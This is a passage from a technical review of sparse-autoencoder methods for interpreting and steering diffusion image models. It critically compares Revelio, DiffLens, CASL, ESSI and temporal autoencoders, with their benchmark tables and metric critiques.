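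The advantage of the SAE is that its edits use few enough features for a person to inspect. In the online demonstration by Surkov and colleagues, an edit transfers either 1 to 64 features or 1,000 to 64,000 neurons. Steering was about as effective without an SAE, so the benchmark supports SAEs more as a way to see and choose what an edit contains than as a way to get better edits.

Surkov and colleagues also counted how many of the selected features came from each block. The block up.0.1 was the most relevant for colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 for the other kinds of edit. Few features came from mid.0, and the researchers conclude that it has little causal impact on the image.

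The counts alone don't support this conclusion, because the ranking measures how much a feature differs between two images, not what it does. For example, down.2.1 also supplied few features, but removing it changed the whole composition, and its features had strong effects in other tests.

RIEBench is also poorly suited to the features that seem typical of the bottleneck. The paired images start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their layouts are often similar. A feature for the left side of a face would be about equally active in the pig and the bunny, and would score near zero however much it mattered. Even if the ranking selected it, the benchmark would average it over the outline and add the same amount at every position. This would spread the feature across the whole face and remove the information it carried. The small pixel changes and the weak effect of removing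 mid.0 are better evidence that the block has little influence.

### Revelio: what each layer distinguishes

Kim and colleagues studied the image content in each layer without editing anything. They added some noise to photographs, ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and recorded activations at the bottleneck and at stages of the up path. They used each layer's activations directly, whereas Surkov and colleagues used block updates. They pooled each grid into a vector of 1,280 numbers and trained a separate SAE with 81,920 features and $k = 32$ for each combination of dataset, layer and time.

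Pooling removes the map that shows where a feature is active. A pooled feature can still respond to an object's position, but only if the network encodes position in the vectors themselves, as SDXL Turbo evidently does. Pooling also reduces the training data to one vector per image. The Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset has about 7,400 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, so the dictionary has eleven features for every photograph. Unless training used many crops or noise samples of each photograph, some features could have memorised small groups of images.

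In the examples for the pet dataset, one bottleneck feature responded to animals on a blanket and another to dogs in profile, whatever the breed. At the second up-path stage, features responded to Persian cats or Newfoundland dogs. At the third, they responded to grass backgrounds or to black and white colouring. But on Caltech-101, a dataset of more varied objects, the bottleneck had features for sailing ships and elephants, while the second up-path stage had features for sketches and for objects on white backgrounds. Kim and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck captures coarse shape, which is enough to tell a ship from an elephant but not a Persian cat from a Siamese.

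To check this on more features, they showed GPT-4o the top ten images for each of 100 features per layer and asked it to choose one of four descriptions.

| Layer | Fine-grained, such as one breed | Similar-looking animals in any position | Objects in similar positions | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 25% | 52% | 22% | 1% |
| First up-path stage | 33% | 46% | 20% | 1% |
| Second up-path stage | 47% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
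| Third up-path stage | 28% | 50% | 20% | 2% |

Only 22 percent of bottleneck features fell into the position category, hardly more than in the first and third up-path stages. Most of the other bottleneck features grouped animals by appearance. Kim and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's answers were noisy and sensitive to the wording of the question, but the table still gives little evidence that the bottleneck mainly represents position. A clearer difference is that bottleneck features are less often specific to one breed than features in the second up-path stage.

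The researchers relied more on label purity, their term for the standard deviation of the class labels among a feature's top ten images, averaged over 1,000 features. Lower scores are better. For Caltech-101, the bottleneck scored 9.35 and the later stages scored 15.65, 21.33 and 25.61. For pets, the scores in the same order were 9.48, 9.90, 8.59 and 9.67.

This measure has a flaw if the labels are ordinary class numbers. Five images from class 1 and five from class 3 have a standard deviation of 1, while five from class 1 and five from class 37 have a standard deviation of 18, although both groups are equally mixed. Ten random pet images from 37 equally common breeds, numbered in order, would score about 10. The average feature in every layer would then be only slightly purer than a random set of pets, even though the chosen examples look very pure.

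The classifier tests are more convincing. Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to identify an image's class from one layer's activations, this time keeping the full grid. The table shows its accuracy at $t = 0.025$, when the image has very little noise.

| Dataset | Bottleneck | First up-path stage | Second up-path stage | Third up-path stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 88.6% | 81.6% |
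| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 51.8% | 50.5% | 65.1% | 50.3% |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 87.6% | 86.5% | 87.7% | 81.1% |

The bottleneck was as good as any layer for telling varied objects apart, but it was 19 percentage points behind the second up-path stage for breeds and 13 behind for aircraft. Resolution probably explains part of the gap, because the second stage has a 32 by 32 grid, with 16 times as many positions as the bottleneck. Resolution can't explain the whole gap, since the third stage has at least as fine a grid and did worse on all three datasets.

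The gap for breeds also appeared in other U-Nets. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the bottleneck reached 56.8 percent and the second up-path stage 84.7 percent. In DeepFloyd IF, which works on pixels instead of compressed images, the figures were 61.2 and 84.1 percent. In the diffusion transformer DiT, the best block was in the middle of the network, at 88.6 percent. These tests use the layers' activations directly, so they don't show that the SAEs found the right features in them.

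When the researchers replaced the empty prompt with one naming the breed that CLIP had guessed, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 85.3 percent at the bottleneck, but only from 88.6 to 90.7 percent at the second up-path stage. Because the prompt often contained the answer, the gain shows that the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 carries a lot of information from the prompt, not that it encodes the animal's appearance better. This makes the bottleneck a plausible place to influence what the image contains.

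*Revelio* offers less evidence on how the layout forms, because its experiments cover times from $t = 0$ to 0.5, while the successful layout edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4 took place between $t = 1$ and 0.6. The bottleneck's label purity for Caltech-101 was best at $t = 0.2$ and much worse at $t = 0.5$, so *Revelio*'s findings may not extend to earlier stages of denoising.

### Possible reasons for the difference from Stable Diffusion 1.4

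Edits at the bottleneck placed objects in a chosen quadrant 80 percent of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but changed little in SDXL Turbo. Both studies edited the update from the bottleneck's attention or transformer block, so the type of activation doesn't explain the difference. Neither study includes an experiment that isolates the cause, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

Part of the contrast may come from the choice of task. The quadrant test measures whether a very strong push at the bottleneck can impose a layout. Surkov and colleagues studied how much the block normally contributes and whether its features help with edits that mostly keep the layout. A block can contribute little and still respond to a strong push. Schaerf and colleagues found a similarly weak contribution in Stable Diffusion, where swapping in the bottleneck activation from another image had almost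 no effect. The two models may therefore not differ much in how much the bottleneck normally contributes.

Edit strength may also help explain the difference, at least for the layout edits. The strongest edits in SDXL Turbo added ten times a feature's existing activation, far less than the nominal strength of the early layout edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4. But strength is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the much weaker early style edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4 also rearranged the scene.

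The number of attention blocks at the coarsest grid size could matter more. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only one, in the bottleneck, so coarse image positions exchange information and receive the prompt only there. In SDXL, six of the eleven transformer blocks work at the coarsest size, including down.2.1, which comes just before the bottleneck. If a U-Net determines the layout at its coarsest resolution, down.2.1 could do much of what the bottleneck does in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The strong effect of removing down.2.1 is consistent with this.

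Distillation to a few steps is a less convincing explanation on its own. An edit in Stable Diffusion 1.4 could build up over about 20 early steps, while one in SDXL Turbo has at most four. But fewer steps should weaken edits in every block, and edits in down.2.1 were still powerful.

The number of steps could still affect edits at the bottleneck more than edits in the down path, because of the skip connections. The output of down.2.1 goes to the up path both through the bottleneck and through a skip connection, so an edit there arrives by both routes in the same pass. An edit in mid.0 arrives alongside an unedited copy of the down.2.1 output. With several steps, the skip connections could carry the edit's effect in later passes, but with one step there are no later passes.

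Testing the SDXL base model could separate these explanations, because it has the same U-Net design as SDXL Turbo without the distillation, and the existing SAEs work on it. Researchers could run the quadrant test on mid.0 and down.2.1 in both models, with edits of the same length relative to each block's normal update. If mid.0 can place objects in the base model but not in SDXL Turbo, distillation is the likely cause. If down.2.1 can place objects in both models and mid.0 can in neither, the likely cause is the architecture. If mid.0 can place objects in both models once the edit is strong enough, the apparent difference came mainly from the edit strengths and tasks that the two groups chose.

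## DiffLens and CASL: finding the features behind a named attribute

An SAE returns thousands of numbered features, and someone who wants to change the age or gender of a generated person has to find the relevant ones. Tinaz and colleagues first labelled the whole dictionary and then looked up features by word. DiffLens, CASL and ESSI instead start from a named attribute or object and search for its features. This search needs labels, text or object outlines. The extra supervision makes a successful edit harder to interpret, because the supervision, rather than the SAE's features, may explain the success.

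### How DiffLens selects and scales features

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) built DiffLens to balance the gender, age and race of people in generated images. They applied it to P2, a face generator that takes no prompt, and to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They worked at the bottleneck in both models to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair.

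DiffLens has three stages. The first trains a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ on bottleneck activations from all denoising times. The P2 dictionary has 4,096 features, learned from 35,000 generated images, and the Stable Diffusion dictionary has 5,120, learned from 100,000. The prompts used for the Stable Diffusion dictionary described face photos of people in various occupations and included a gender, age group or race, so this dictionary is much more specialised than one trained on general captions.

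The second stage scores every feature for a class such as "male". Shi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the bottleneck activation. Let $F(z)$ be the probability it gives when the feature activations are $z$. The score of feature $i$ in one image is

$$S_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(z' + a(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_i}\,da$$

where $z'$ is a reference point, which for P2 is all zeros. The formula raises all features gradually from the reference to their actual values and adds up how much feature $i$ changes the probability on the way. Suppose that $F$ is the logistic function of $-1 + z_1 + 0.5z_2$, and that an image has a moustache feature at $z_1 = 2$ and a short-hair feature at $z_2 = 1$. The probability rises from 0.27 to 0.82. The moustache feature gets 0.44 of this increase and the short-hair feature gets 0.11. The researchers summed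 the scores over 1,000 images and all timesteps and kept the 30 highest-scoring features.

Because the classifier and the SAE's decoder are both linear, a feature scores highly if it is strongly active and its decoder direction points the same way as the classifier's. In effect, DiffLens splits the classifier's direction into SAE features and keeps the largest components.

The last stage multiplies the activations of the selected features by $\beta$ during generation. With $A$ as the set of selected features, the edited activation is

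$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in A}(\beta - 1)\,z_i f_i$$

With $\beta = 1.5$, a feature active at 4 adds twice its decoder direction, and an inactive feature adds nothing. Scaling can therefore only strengthen signs of a class that are already in the activation. It probably changes the mix of people mainly by moving images that were close to the boundary between classes across it.

Shi and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for old age, 5 for Black people and 1.5 for Asian and Indian people. For age and race, the program picks one class uniformly at random for each batch of images and scales only that class's features.

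### Balancing gender, age and race

The main measure is fairness discrepancy (FD), the distance between the mix of classes in the generated images and an even mix. Before any edit, P2 scored 0.226 for gender, which corresponds to a 34–66 split, since $\sqrt{0.16^2 + 0.16^2} = 0.226$. The worst possible score is 0.71 for the two gender classes, 0.82 for the three age groups and 0.87 for the four race classes, so scores for different attributes are not directly comparable. The researchers measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better for both FD and FID.

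The P2 results come from 10,000 images per attribute. Among the baselines, Latent Editing is Asyrp, H-Distribution uses a classifier at the bottleneck to guide a whole batch towards the target mix, and Activation edits the most active individual neurons.

| Method on P2 | Gender FD | Gender FID | Age FD | Age FID | Race FD | Race FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.226 | 33.4 | 0.592 | 33.4 | 0.718 | 33.4 |
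| Latent Editing | 0.003 | 29.9 | 0.606 | 33.7 | 0.317 | 34.6 |
| H-Distribution | 0.048 | 31.3 | 0.511 | 34.2 | 0.494 | 36.2 |
| Activation | 0.190 | 34.3 | 0.544 | 48.9 | 0.700 | 46.1 |
| DiffLens | 0.002 | 31.9 | 0.401 | 31.7 | 0.447 | 33.5 |

DiffLens did no better than Asyrp on gender. With 10,000 images, sampling error alone is about 0.007, and a researcher can adjust $\beta$ until the split is even. DiffLens did best on age, though its result was still far from even. Asyrp did better than DiffLens on race. For all three attributes, DiffLens kept the images closest to the originals, as measured by CLIP similarity.

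The Stable Diffusion test used prompts for the face of a doctor, a firefighter, a nurse and a receptionist, with 500 images each. Two later studies followed the same protocol without an SAE. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) presented ICM, which trains linear probes throughout the network and adds the probe's direction at the few layers where the probes separate the classes best. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) trained a small network that takes the bottleneck activation and predicts how an image–text model will represent the finished image. The method then steers each image towards a sentence such as "a photo of an old person", so it needs no labelled images.

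Both studies compare their results with the published DiffLens scores. d'Audiffret and colleagues also reran the unedited model and got the same scores as Shi and colleagues, which makes comparisons across the papers more trustworthy. Latent Direction, another baseline, learns a bottleneck vector for each class, and Finetuning retrains the model.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender FD | Gender FID | Age FD | Age FID | Race FD | Race FID |
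|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.564 | 120.1 | 0.752 | 120.1 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 | 166.1 | 0.682 | 200.9 | 0.524 | 153.1 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 | 151.7 | 0.506 | 147.7 | 0.544 | 126.9 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 129.4 | 0.052 | 113.8 | 0.175 | 128.3 |
| Finetuning | 0.050 | 161.5 | 0.746 | 161.5 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 112.8 | 0.049 | 99.2 | 0.401 | 119.9 |
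| ICM | 0.087 | 122.1 | 0.133 | 114.9 | 0.266 | 116.9 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 113.8 | 0.206 | 110.6 | 0.195 | 114.7 |

DiffLens has the best scores for gender and age. Its gender score corresponds to an average split of about 53 to 47, compared with 90 to 10 before editing. Even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.025 with 500 images per prompt, so there is little room for improvement.

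DiffLens is weakest on race. Shi and colleagues suggest that racial categories are hard to define and measure in pictures of people who don't exist, and that the training data may be unbalanced. The scaling rule may also contribute, because multiplying a rare group's features, even by 5, does little if they are seldom active. Latent Direction and ICM, which add a direction whether or not it is already present, both did better on race. They also differ from DiffLens in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as adding the same DiffLens features instead of scaling them.

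The strengths that Shi and colleagues list cannot have produced the FD of 0.049 for age on Stable Diffusion. They change only the features for old age, and only in about a third of batches. Before editing, at least 90 percent of people were in one age group on average, presumably adults. About 60 percent would therefore remain in that group, and FD could not fall much below 0.33.

In the version of the test that Zaleska and colleagues describe, "young" means under 20, so a perfect FD score for age requires a third of the doctors to be children or teenagers. FD measures whether a method can reach a chosen mix, but it is little help in judging whether that mix is desirable. The FID reference for Stable Diffusion is FFHQ, a collection of real face photographs that covers a wide range of ages. Generating more varied ages can therefore lower FID even if the individual images look no better, which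 may explain part of the fall from 120.1 to 99.2.

### What the autoencoder adds to DiffLens

Shi and colleagues tested how much the SAE contributes to gender balancing on P2. They selected either SAE features or the network's own neurons, and ranked them by either activation or the attribution score.

| What the edit changes | Ranking | FD | FID | CLIP similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
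| Neurons | Activation | 0.190 | 34.3 | 0.806 |
| SAE features | Activation | 0.303 | 32.7 | 0.939 |
| Neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 41.7 | 0.860 |
| SAE features | Attribution | 0.002 | 31.9 | 0.948 |

Attribution accounts for most of the improvement in balance. Selecting SAE features by activation alone made the imbalance worse than no edit (0.303 against 0.226). The SAE's clearest benefit is preserving the rest of the image: editing features changed the pictures much less than editing neurons ranked the same way. This is good evidence that the dictionary is a better basis for editing than single neurons, though it covers only one attribute in one model.

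A single neuron is a weak baseline, however, because a linear probe can use all neurons at once. ICM does this without an SAE and comes fairly close to DiffLens for gender and age. The comparison doesn't isolate the SAE's effect, because ICM edits several layers, which for gender are the self-attention layer in the bottleneck and three on the up path. Zaleska and colleagues criticise earlier work for choosing the bottleneck by habit, yet their probes were most accurate around the middle of the network. Adding a probe's direction at the bottleneck alone, with the strength set to match DiffLens on FD, would show how much the SAE helps.

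The SAE also lets a researcher inspect the selected features one by one. Those selected for gender included short hair, moustaches and a lowered head. A feature for faces seen from the side appeared for both gender and age, and Shi and colleagues connect it with images of older men. DiffLens evidently changes gender partly by changing things that tend to accompany it in the model's images. This is informative about the model's stereotypes, but it also means the edit doesn't isolate gender.

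Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their features capture aspects of a concept and may not represent the whole. They report an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 between features as evidence that each feature has one meaning. But random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Low similarity shows that the features differ from each other, but a feature can differ from all the others and still respond to several unrelated things.

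### CASL: a trained direction for each feature

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, argue that labels given to features after training are unreliable for images. A smile, for example, involves the mouth, cheeks and eyes, so the images that activate a feature most may share several attributes. Their method, Concept-Aligned Sparse Latents, uses text to connect features with named concepts.

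The experiments use models that generate faces, churches and dogs without a prompt. In each model, the bottleneck is an 8 by 8 grid of 512-dimensional vectors. The SAE uses an L1 penalty rather than TopK, takes the denoising time as an input, and covers the first half of denoising, from $t = 1$ to 0.5. Its dictionary has 65,536 features according to the main experiments, though the appendix gives a setting that would produce 16,384.

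After training the SAE, He and colleagues froze it and trained a linear map for each concept on 1,000 real images. The map turns feature activations into a change at the bottleneck:

$$\Delta x = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta$$

Training uses almost the same CLIP-based loss as Asyrp. Each column $w_i$ of $W_\Delta$ is therefore a direction learned for feature $i$.

The method ranks features by the size of their weights in the map and edits with the top few, usually just one. If $I$ is the selected set and $\alpha$ the strength, the change is

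$$\Delta x = \alpha\sum_{i\in I} z_i w_i$$

For smiling, $\alpha$ was 128. The main text describes a single injection during sampling, but the appendix describes one at every step from $t = 1$ to 0.5, or about 50 injections. This discrepancy matters when comparing the method with the claim by Ijishakin and colleagues that editing one feature at one step is enough.

*SAEmnesia* (2025) presented a supervised SAE for erasing concepts four months before CASL. According to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), this SAE ties each labelled concept to a designated feature. He and colleagues describe CASL as the first supervised alignment of a diffusion model's internal representations with human concepts, but its novelty is narrower than that. CASL is new in leaving the SAE unsupervised and learning the connection to concepts afterwards.

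### The Editing Precision Ratio

To score edits, He and colleagues introduced the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR). A classifier scores each image for the target attribute and for $L$ other attributes, before and after the edit. For $N$ image pairs $x_n$ and $x'_n$,

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n |f_{\text{target}}(x'_n) - f_{\text{target}}(x_n)|}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_n |f_j(x'_n) - f_j(x_n)|}$$

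The scores $f$ are the classifier's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities. Suppose an edit for smiling changes the smiling score by 4 in one face and 2 in another, an average of 3. If the average changes for beard, age and hair colour are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.6, their mean is 0.7 and the EPR is 3/0.7, or about 4.3. An edit that changes every attribute by the same amount has an EPR of 1.

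The ratio makes strong and weak edits easier to compare, but it can hide serious failures. Because it uses absolute values, an edit that adds a smile to one face (+4) and removes one from the other (−2) gets the same 4.3. Averaging can also hide a large side effect. The face data have 40 labelled attributes, so the denominator averages the changes in the 39 other than smiling. If an edit changes smiling by 3, age by 3 and the other 38 attributes by 0.3 each, the denominator is only 0.37 and the EPR is 8.1, even though age changed as much as smiling.

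The main comparison used 32 faces per attribute and CASL's single top feature. The table gives the EPR and its spread. SwiftEdit, MasaCtrl and Concept Sliders are editing methods for text-to-image models.

| Attribute | CASL | Asyrp | SwiftEdit | MasaCtrl | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 ± 2.32 | 3.20 ± 2.18 | 3.36 ± 2.06 | 1.69 ± 1.38 | 0.95 ± 0.48 |
| Big nose | 1.06 ± 0.61 | 0.94 ± 0.61 | 0.87 ± 0.63 | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 1.04 ± 0.78 |
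| Young | 1.82 ± 1.12 | 1.69 ± 1.22 | 1.54 ± 0.99 | 1.43 ± 0.71 | 0.94 ± 0.77 |
| Beard | 2.16 ± 1.08 | 1.74 ± 1.27 | 1.26 ± 0.88 | 2.06 ± 1.54 | 0.92 ± 0.38 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 ± 1.21 | 1.17 ± 1.00 | 1.30 ± 1.01 | 1.17 ± 0.68 | 0.76 ± 0.55 |

CASL has the highest average in every row, but most of its leads are small. If the spreads are standard deviations across the 32 faces, its lead over SwiftEdit for smiling is about two standard errors. For the other four attributes, its lead over the next best method is 0.03 to 0.13, with standard errors of 0.17 to 0.33. The Asyrp baseline was also at a disadvantage because He and colleagues trained it on 100 images, whereas Kwon and colleagues had used 1,000.

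Even the lead for smiling depends on which classifier is used for scoring. He et al. repeated the scoring with three other classifiers, all trained on the same face labels.

| Classifier | CASL | SwiftEdit | Asyrp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, used in the main comparison | 4.47 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.24 | 4.52 | 3.49 |
| VGG16 | 3.63 | 4.68 | 3.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 |

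SwiftEdit scores better than CASL on EPR with three of the four classifiers. He et al. advise using EPR only to compare methods under a single classifier, but here the better method depends on which classifier is used. The EPR results therefore don't establish that CASL is more precise than the best alternatives.

Other measures better support the claim that CASL preserves the original image. For smiling, CASL's edited faces had a face-recognition similarity of 0.57 to the originals, compared with 0.36 for SwiftEdit and 0.24 for Asyrp. CASL also had the lowest LPIPS of all the editing methods on all eight church and dog concepts. It had the best CLIP match to the target text on only two of them, "wooden" and "puppy", so its edits may simply have been gentler.

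### Whether CASL's edits validate its features

He et al. present CASL as a test of whether a feature corresponds to a concept. But the edit moves the activation along $w_i$, which CLIP training produced, and never uses the feature's decoder direction $f_i$. A successful edit therefore shows that training found a useful direction, but not that the SAE had already found one.

For example, suppose activations have two numbers, and feature 7 has the decoder direction (1, 0) and represents a visible mouth. Training the map gives feature 7 the column (0, 1), which produces a smile. Feature 7 is active on the mouth in nearly every face, so the edit adds (0, 1) there. The smile appears and little else changes, although feature 7 doesn't represent smiling.

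The multiplication by $z_i$ makes such a case plausible. If a feature were active only in smiling faces, its activation in a neutral face would be zero, and CASL could not use it to add a smile to that face. A usable feature must therefore be at least slightly active before the smile exists. If its activation is similar in all faces, the edit is almost a fixed shift, much like the averaged smile shift that already worked in Asyrp.

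Tests with simple classifiers also suggest that the top feature alone does not reliably detect its concept. A classifier using only the highest-ranked feature identified smiling with 67 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the top 16 features, accuracy rose to 99 percent for smiling, but only to 82 percent for a big nose and 86 percent for youth. Information about a smile seems to be spread over several features. However, editing with more features lowered the EPR, even though using more features improved detection.

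A stronger test of the dictionary would keep the selected feature and replace $w_i$ with $f_i$. Another would train the same map on random combinations of neurons instead of SAE features. If the resulting edits were just as precise, the precision would come from the map. DiffLens provides better evidence about the dictionary because its edits use the SAE's decoder directions, although it changes 30 of them at once.

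### ESSI: one set of features for removal and insertion

If a set of features represents an object, weakening them should remove the object and adding them should insert it. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tested both on the 20 objects of UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts from image models. The experiments used SDXL Turbo with one denoising step and the SAEs from Surkov and colleagues. The search for an object's features works as follows:

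1. Generate images of the object from 25 prompts and outline it in each one with a segmentation model.
2. Rank the features by their share of the total activation inside the object's outline, minus their share inside the outlines of other objects.
3. Train a linear classifier on the top-ranked features to distinguish positions inside the outline from those outside it.
4. Find the smallest number of features, up to 64, that reaches 95 percent of the accuracy achieved with the whole dictionary.

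The last step uses binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible numbers and so needs only six or seven classifiers. ESSI then sets the edit strength with another classifier that works on the block's original activations. For removal, it uses the weakest edit that leaves the object detectable at no more than 5 percent of the positions where the classifier detected it before. For insertion, it adds the features' decoder directions inside the outline of a different object until the classifier detects the new object at 95 percent of positions. Baker also tried a slower search for the removal strength, which generates and scores images at seven strengths, and reused the result for insertion.

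The main results come from down.2.1, the block just before the bottleneck, because it worked best in preliminary tests. With the automatic strength, the object disappeared from 68 percent of images, and 99 percent of the images of other objects remained recognisable. An object can still appear in the image after an edit has nearly eliminated it from one block's activations, as judged by a classifier. Later blocks also receive the prompt and can restore the object.

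Baker scores removal by averaging these two percentages. Doing nothing scores about 0.5, because every other object remains. For insertion, Baker uses EPR with a classifier for the 20 objects. The table shows results with the slower search, for ESSI and for SAeUron, an earlier SAE method for erasing concepts.

| Block | ESSI removal | ESSI insertion (EPR) | SAeUron removal | SAeUron insertion (EPR) |
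|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.91 | 2.64 | 0.96 | 2.48 |
| mid.0 (bottleneck) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| up.0.0 | 0.85 | 1.26 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| up.0.1 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

At down.2.1, the same features can remove an object and insert it elsewhere, and insertion uses the features' own decoder directions. This is better evidence for the features than CASL's edits. Two older methods that choose features with linear classifiers performed almost as well as ESSI with the automatic strength, so the result doesn't depend much on how ESSI ranks features.

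ESSI's main advantage is that it needs less computation. Selecting features for one object takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than CASL and 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron. But the scores in the table also required the slower search, which adds about 31,000 trillion operations. With the search included, ESSI uses about an eighth as many operations as SAeUron. Without it, using only the automatic strengths, ESSI scored 0.83 for removal and 1.99 for insertion.

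CASL did poorly in the same experiments. Its removal score was about 0.5 at both down.2.1 and the bottleneck, and its EPR stayed below 0.7. This is weak evidence against the original method, because Baker had to choose an optimiser and learning rate that He and colleagues don't specify, and applied CASL to varied objects instead of faces. Baker also describes the original as using Stable Diffusion 1.5, although CASL's own models were the face, church and dog generators. For 13 of the 20 objects at down.2.1, the insertion EPR was 0.000, which is what CASL's formula gives when the chosen feature is inactive in the image. A smile feature can build on the mouth in any face, but an image of a bear may not activate any feature that CASL could use to produce a sandwich.

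The bottleneck was the worst of the four blocks for insertion. An EPR below 1 means that the edit changed the classifier's score for the intended object less than it changed the average score for the others. Baker chose the strengths separately for each block, so weak edits don't obviously explain the result. Even with the automatic insertion strength, which is meant to make the bottleneck activations look like the new object, ESSI's EPR there was only 1.13. This agrees with the small effects that Surkov and colleagues found at the same block. It doesn't contradict the DiffLens results, which come from different models and concern attributes of faces already in the image.

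## Residualized and shared autoencoders: following features through denoising

Baker's edits took place in a single denoising step. Stable Diffusion usually takes about 50 steps, and each one passes through the bottleneck, so every grid position there produces a series of about 50 activation vectors. One feature may appear when the layout forms and persist to the end, while another may respond only to finished textures. How the SAE treats time determines whether a researcher can follow a feature across these steps.

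### Separate, pooled and time-conditioned dictionaries

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE at each of three points in the denoising process. These SAEs show what the bottleneck represents at each point, but we can't follow a single feature from one SAE to the next.

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained one SAE for each of two up-path blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using activations pooled from all 50 sampling steps. They did not give the SAEs the step number. Each feature therefore has the same index and decoder direction at every step, so its activation can be followed through denoising. The SAEs also worked with 100 sampling steps, twice the original number.

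The weakness of pooling is that each feature has the same direction at every timestep. The network may represent a dog with a direction that gradually rotates as the noise clears. A pooled SAE would then need several features in succession to represent the dog, and each feature's activation curve would rise and fall even though the dog was present throughout. Surkov and colleagues also assume fixed directions when they reuse their one-step SAEs in longer runs.

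An SAE can also receive the time as an input. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, did this for diffusion transformers, mainly PixArt-α. A small network turns the time into a scale and a shift, which adjust the activation before it reaches the encoder:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

If activations are twice as large late in denoising as early on, a late scale of −0.5 makes them the same size, so the encoder can detect the same pattern at both times. The decoder doesn't change with time, so a feature whose direction rotates during denoising remains a problem.

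The benefit was modest. Averaged over 28 layers, the error on new images fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction rose from 0.935 to 0.944. When Huang and colleagues generated images from the reconstructed activations, the FID in their main comparison was 7.93 with a plain SAE and 7.45 with the time-conditioned one, compared with 7.30 for the unmodified model. But in a test of individual layers, the plain SAE did better at block 27, with an FID of 7.34 against 7.64.

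*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tested time conditioning more directly by removing it. The study trained transcoders, sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input, on FLUX Schnell, which processes image and text in separate streams. Time conditioning made almost no difference in the image stream. At layer 12, the relative error was 0.287 either way, with 192 active features with conditioning and 202 without. In the text stream at the same layer, the transcoder without conditioning needed 109 active features to match the error that the conditioned transcoder reached with 23.

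A likely reason is that an encoder can detect the noise level from the image activations, whereas the prompt is the same at every step. Activations at the U-Net bottleneck belong to image positions, so conditioning a bottleneck SAE on the timestep may achieve little. However, FLUX Schnell takes only four steps, and this may not hold for a 50-step model, which covers many more noise levels.

The 2025 preprint of *TIDE* also describes a training loss that penalises differences between neighbouring steps. The loss makes features easier to follow, but it also makes their smoothness weak evidence about the network. Sudden changes are more informative because they occur despite the penalty. Huang and colleagues reported a sudden change around when contours form in the image.

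### Training on whole trajectories

The remaining option is to treat a grid position's trajectory, meaning its whole series of activations across timesteps, as a single training example. Each feature then has one activation for the entire trajectory and a separate decoder direction for each timestep, so the direction can rotate during denoising while the feature stays the same.

Yeung and colleagues found that this approach needs a correction, because most of what is in an activation was already there at the previous time. They published their solution, the residualized temporal SAE or ReSAE, in May 2026 and later revised the paper. It removes whatever a linear model can predict from the previous activation and trains the SAE on the rest. (*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* applies a related idea to text, where each feature learns how long to persist from one token to the next.)

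The main experiments used the bottleneck attention block's update in Stable Diffusion 1.5, recorded during the pass with the prompt. Yeung and colleagues generated 50,000 training images in 50 steps each and kept the activations at six times, roughly $t = 0.98$, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. This gave 3.2 million trajectories of 7,680 numbers each. The dictionary has 3,840 features, half the input dimension, so it is not overcomplete in the usual sense. On average, 50 features are active per trajectory, or about eight per saved time.

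Let $\bar a_i$ be the activation at saved time $i$, from 0 to 5, after the researchers have given every channel a mean of zero and a variance of one. A matrix $P_i$ and an offset $c_i$, fitted by linear regression, predict it from the activation before. The residual is the part that the prediction misses:

$$r_i = \bar a_i - (P_i\,\bar a_{i-1} + c_i)$$

The SAE receives the first activation and the five residuals:

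$$y = [\bar a_0, r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4, r_5]$$

A second rescaling, applied separately to each of the six parts, prevents any part from dominating the loss. Each grid position has its own five matrices. Together the matrices contain about 524 million weights, nine times as many as the SAE, but fitting them took less than one GPU-hour. On new images they explained 67 percent of the variance of the later activations, compared with 57 percent when assuming no change since the previous saved time.

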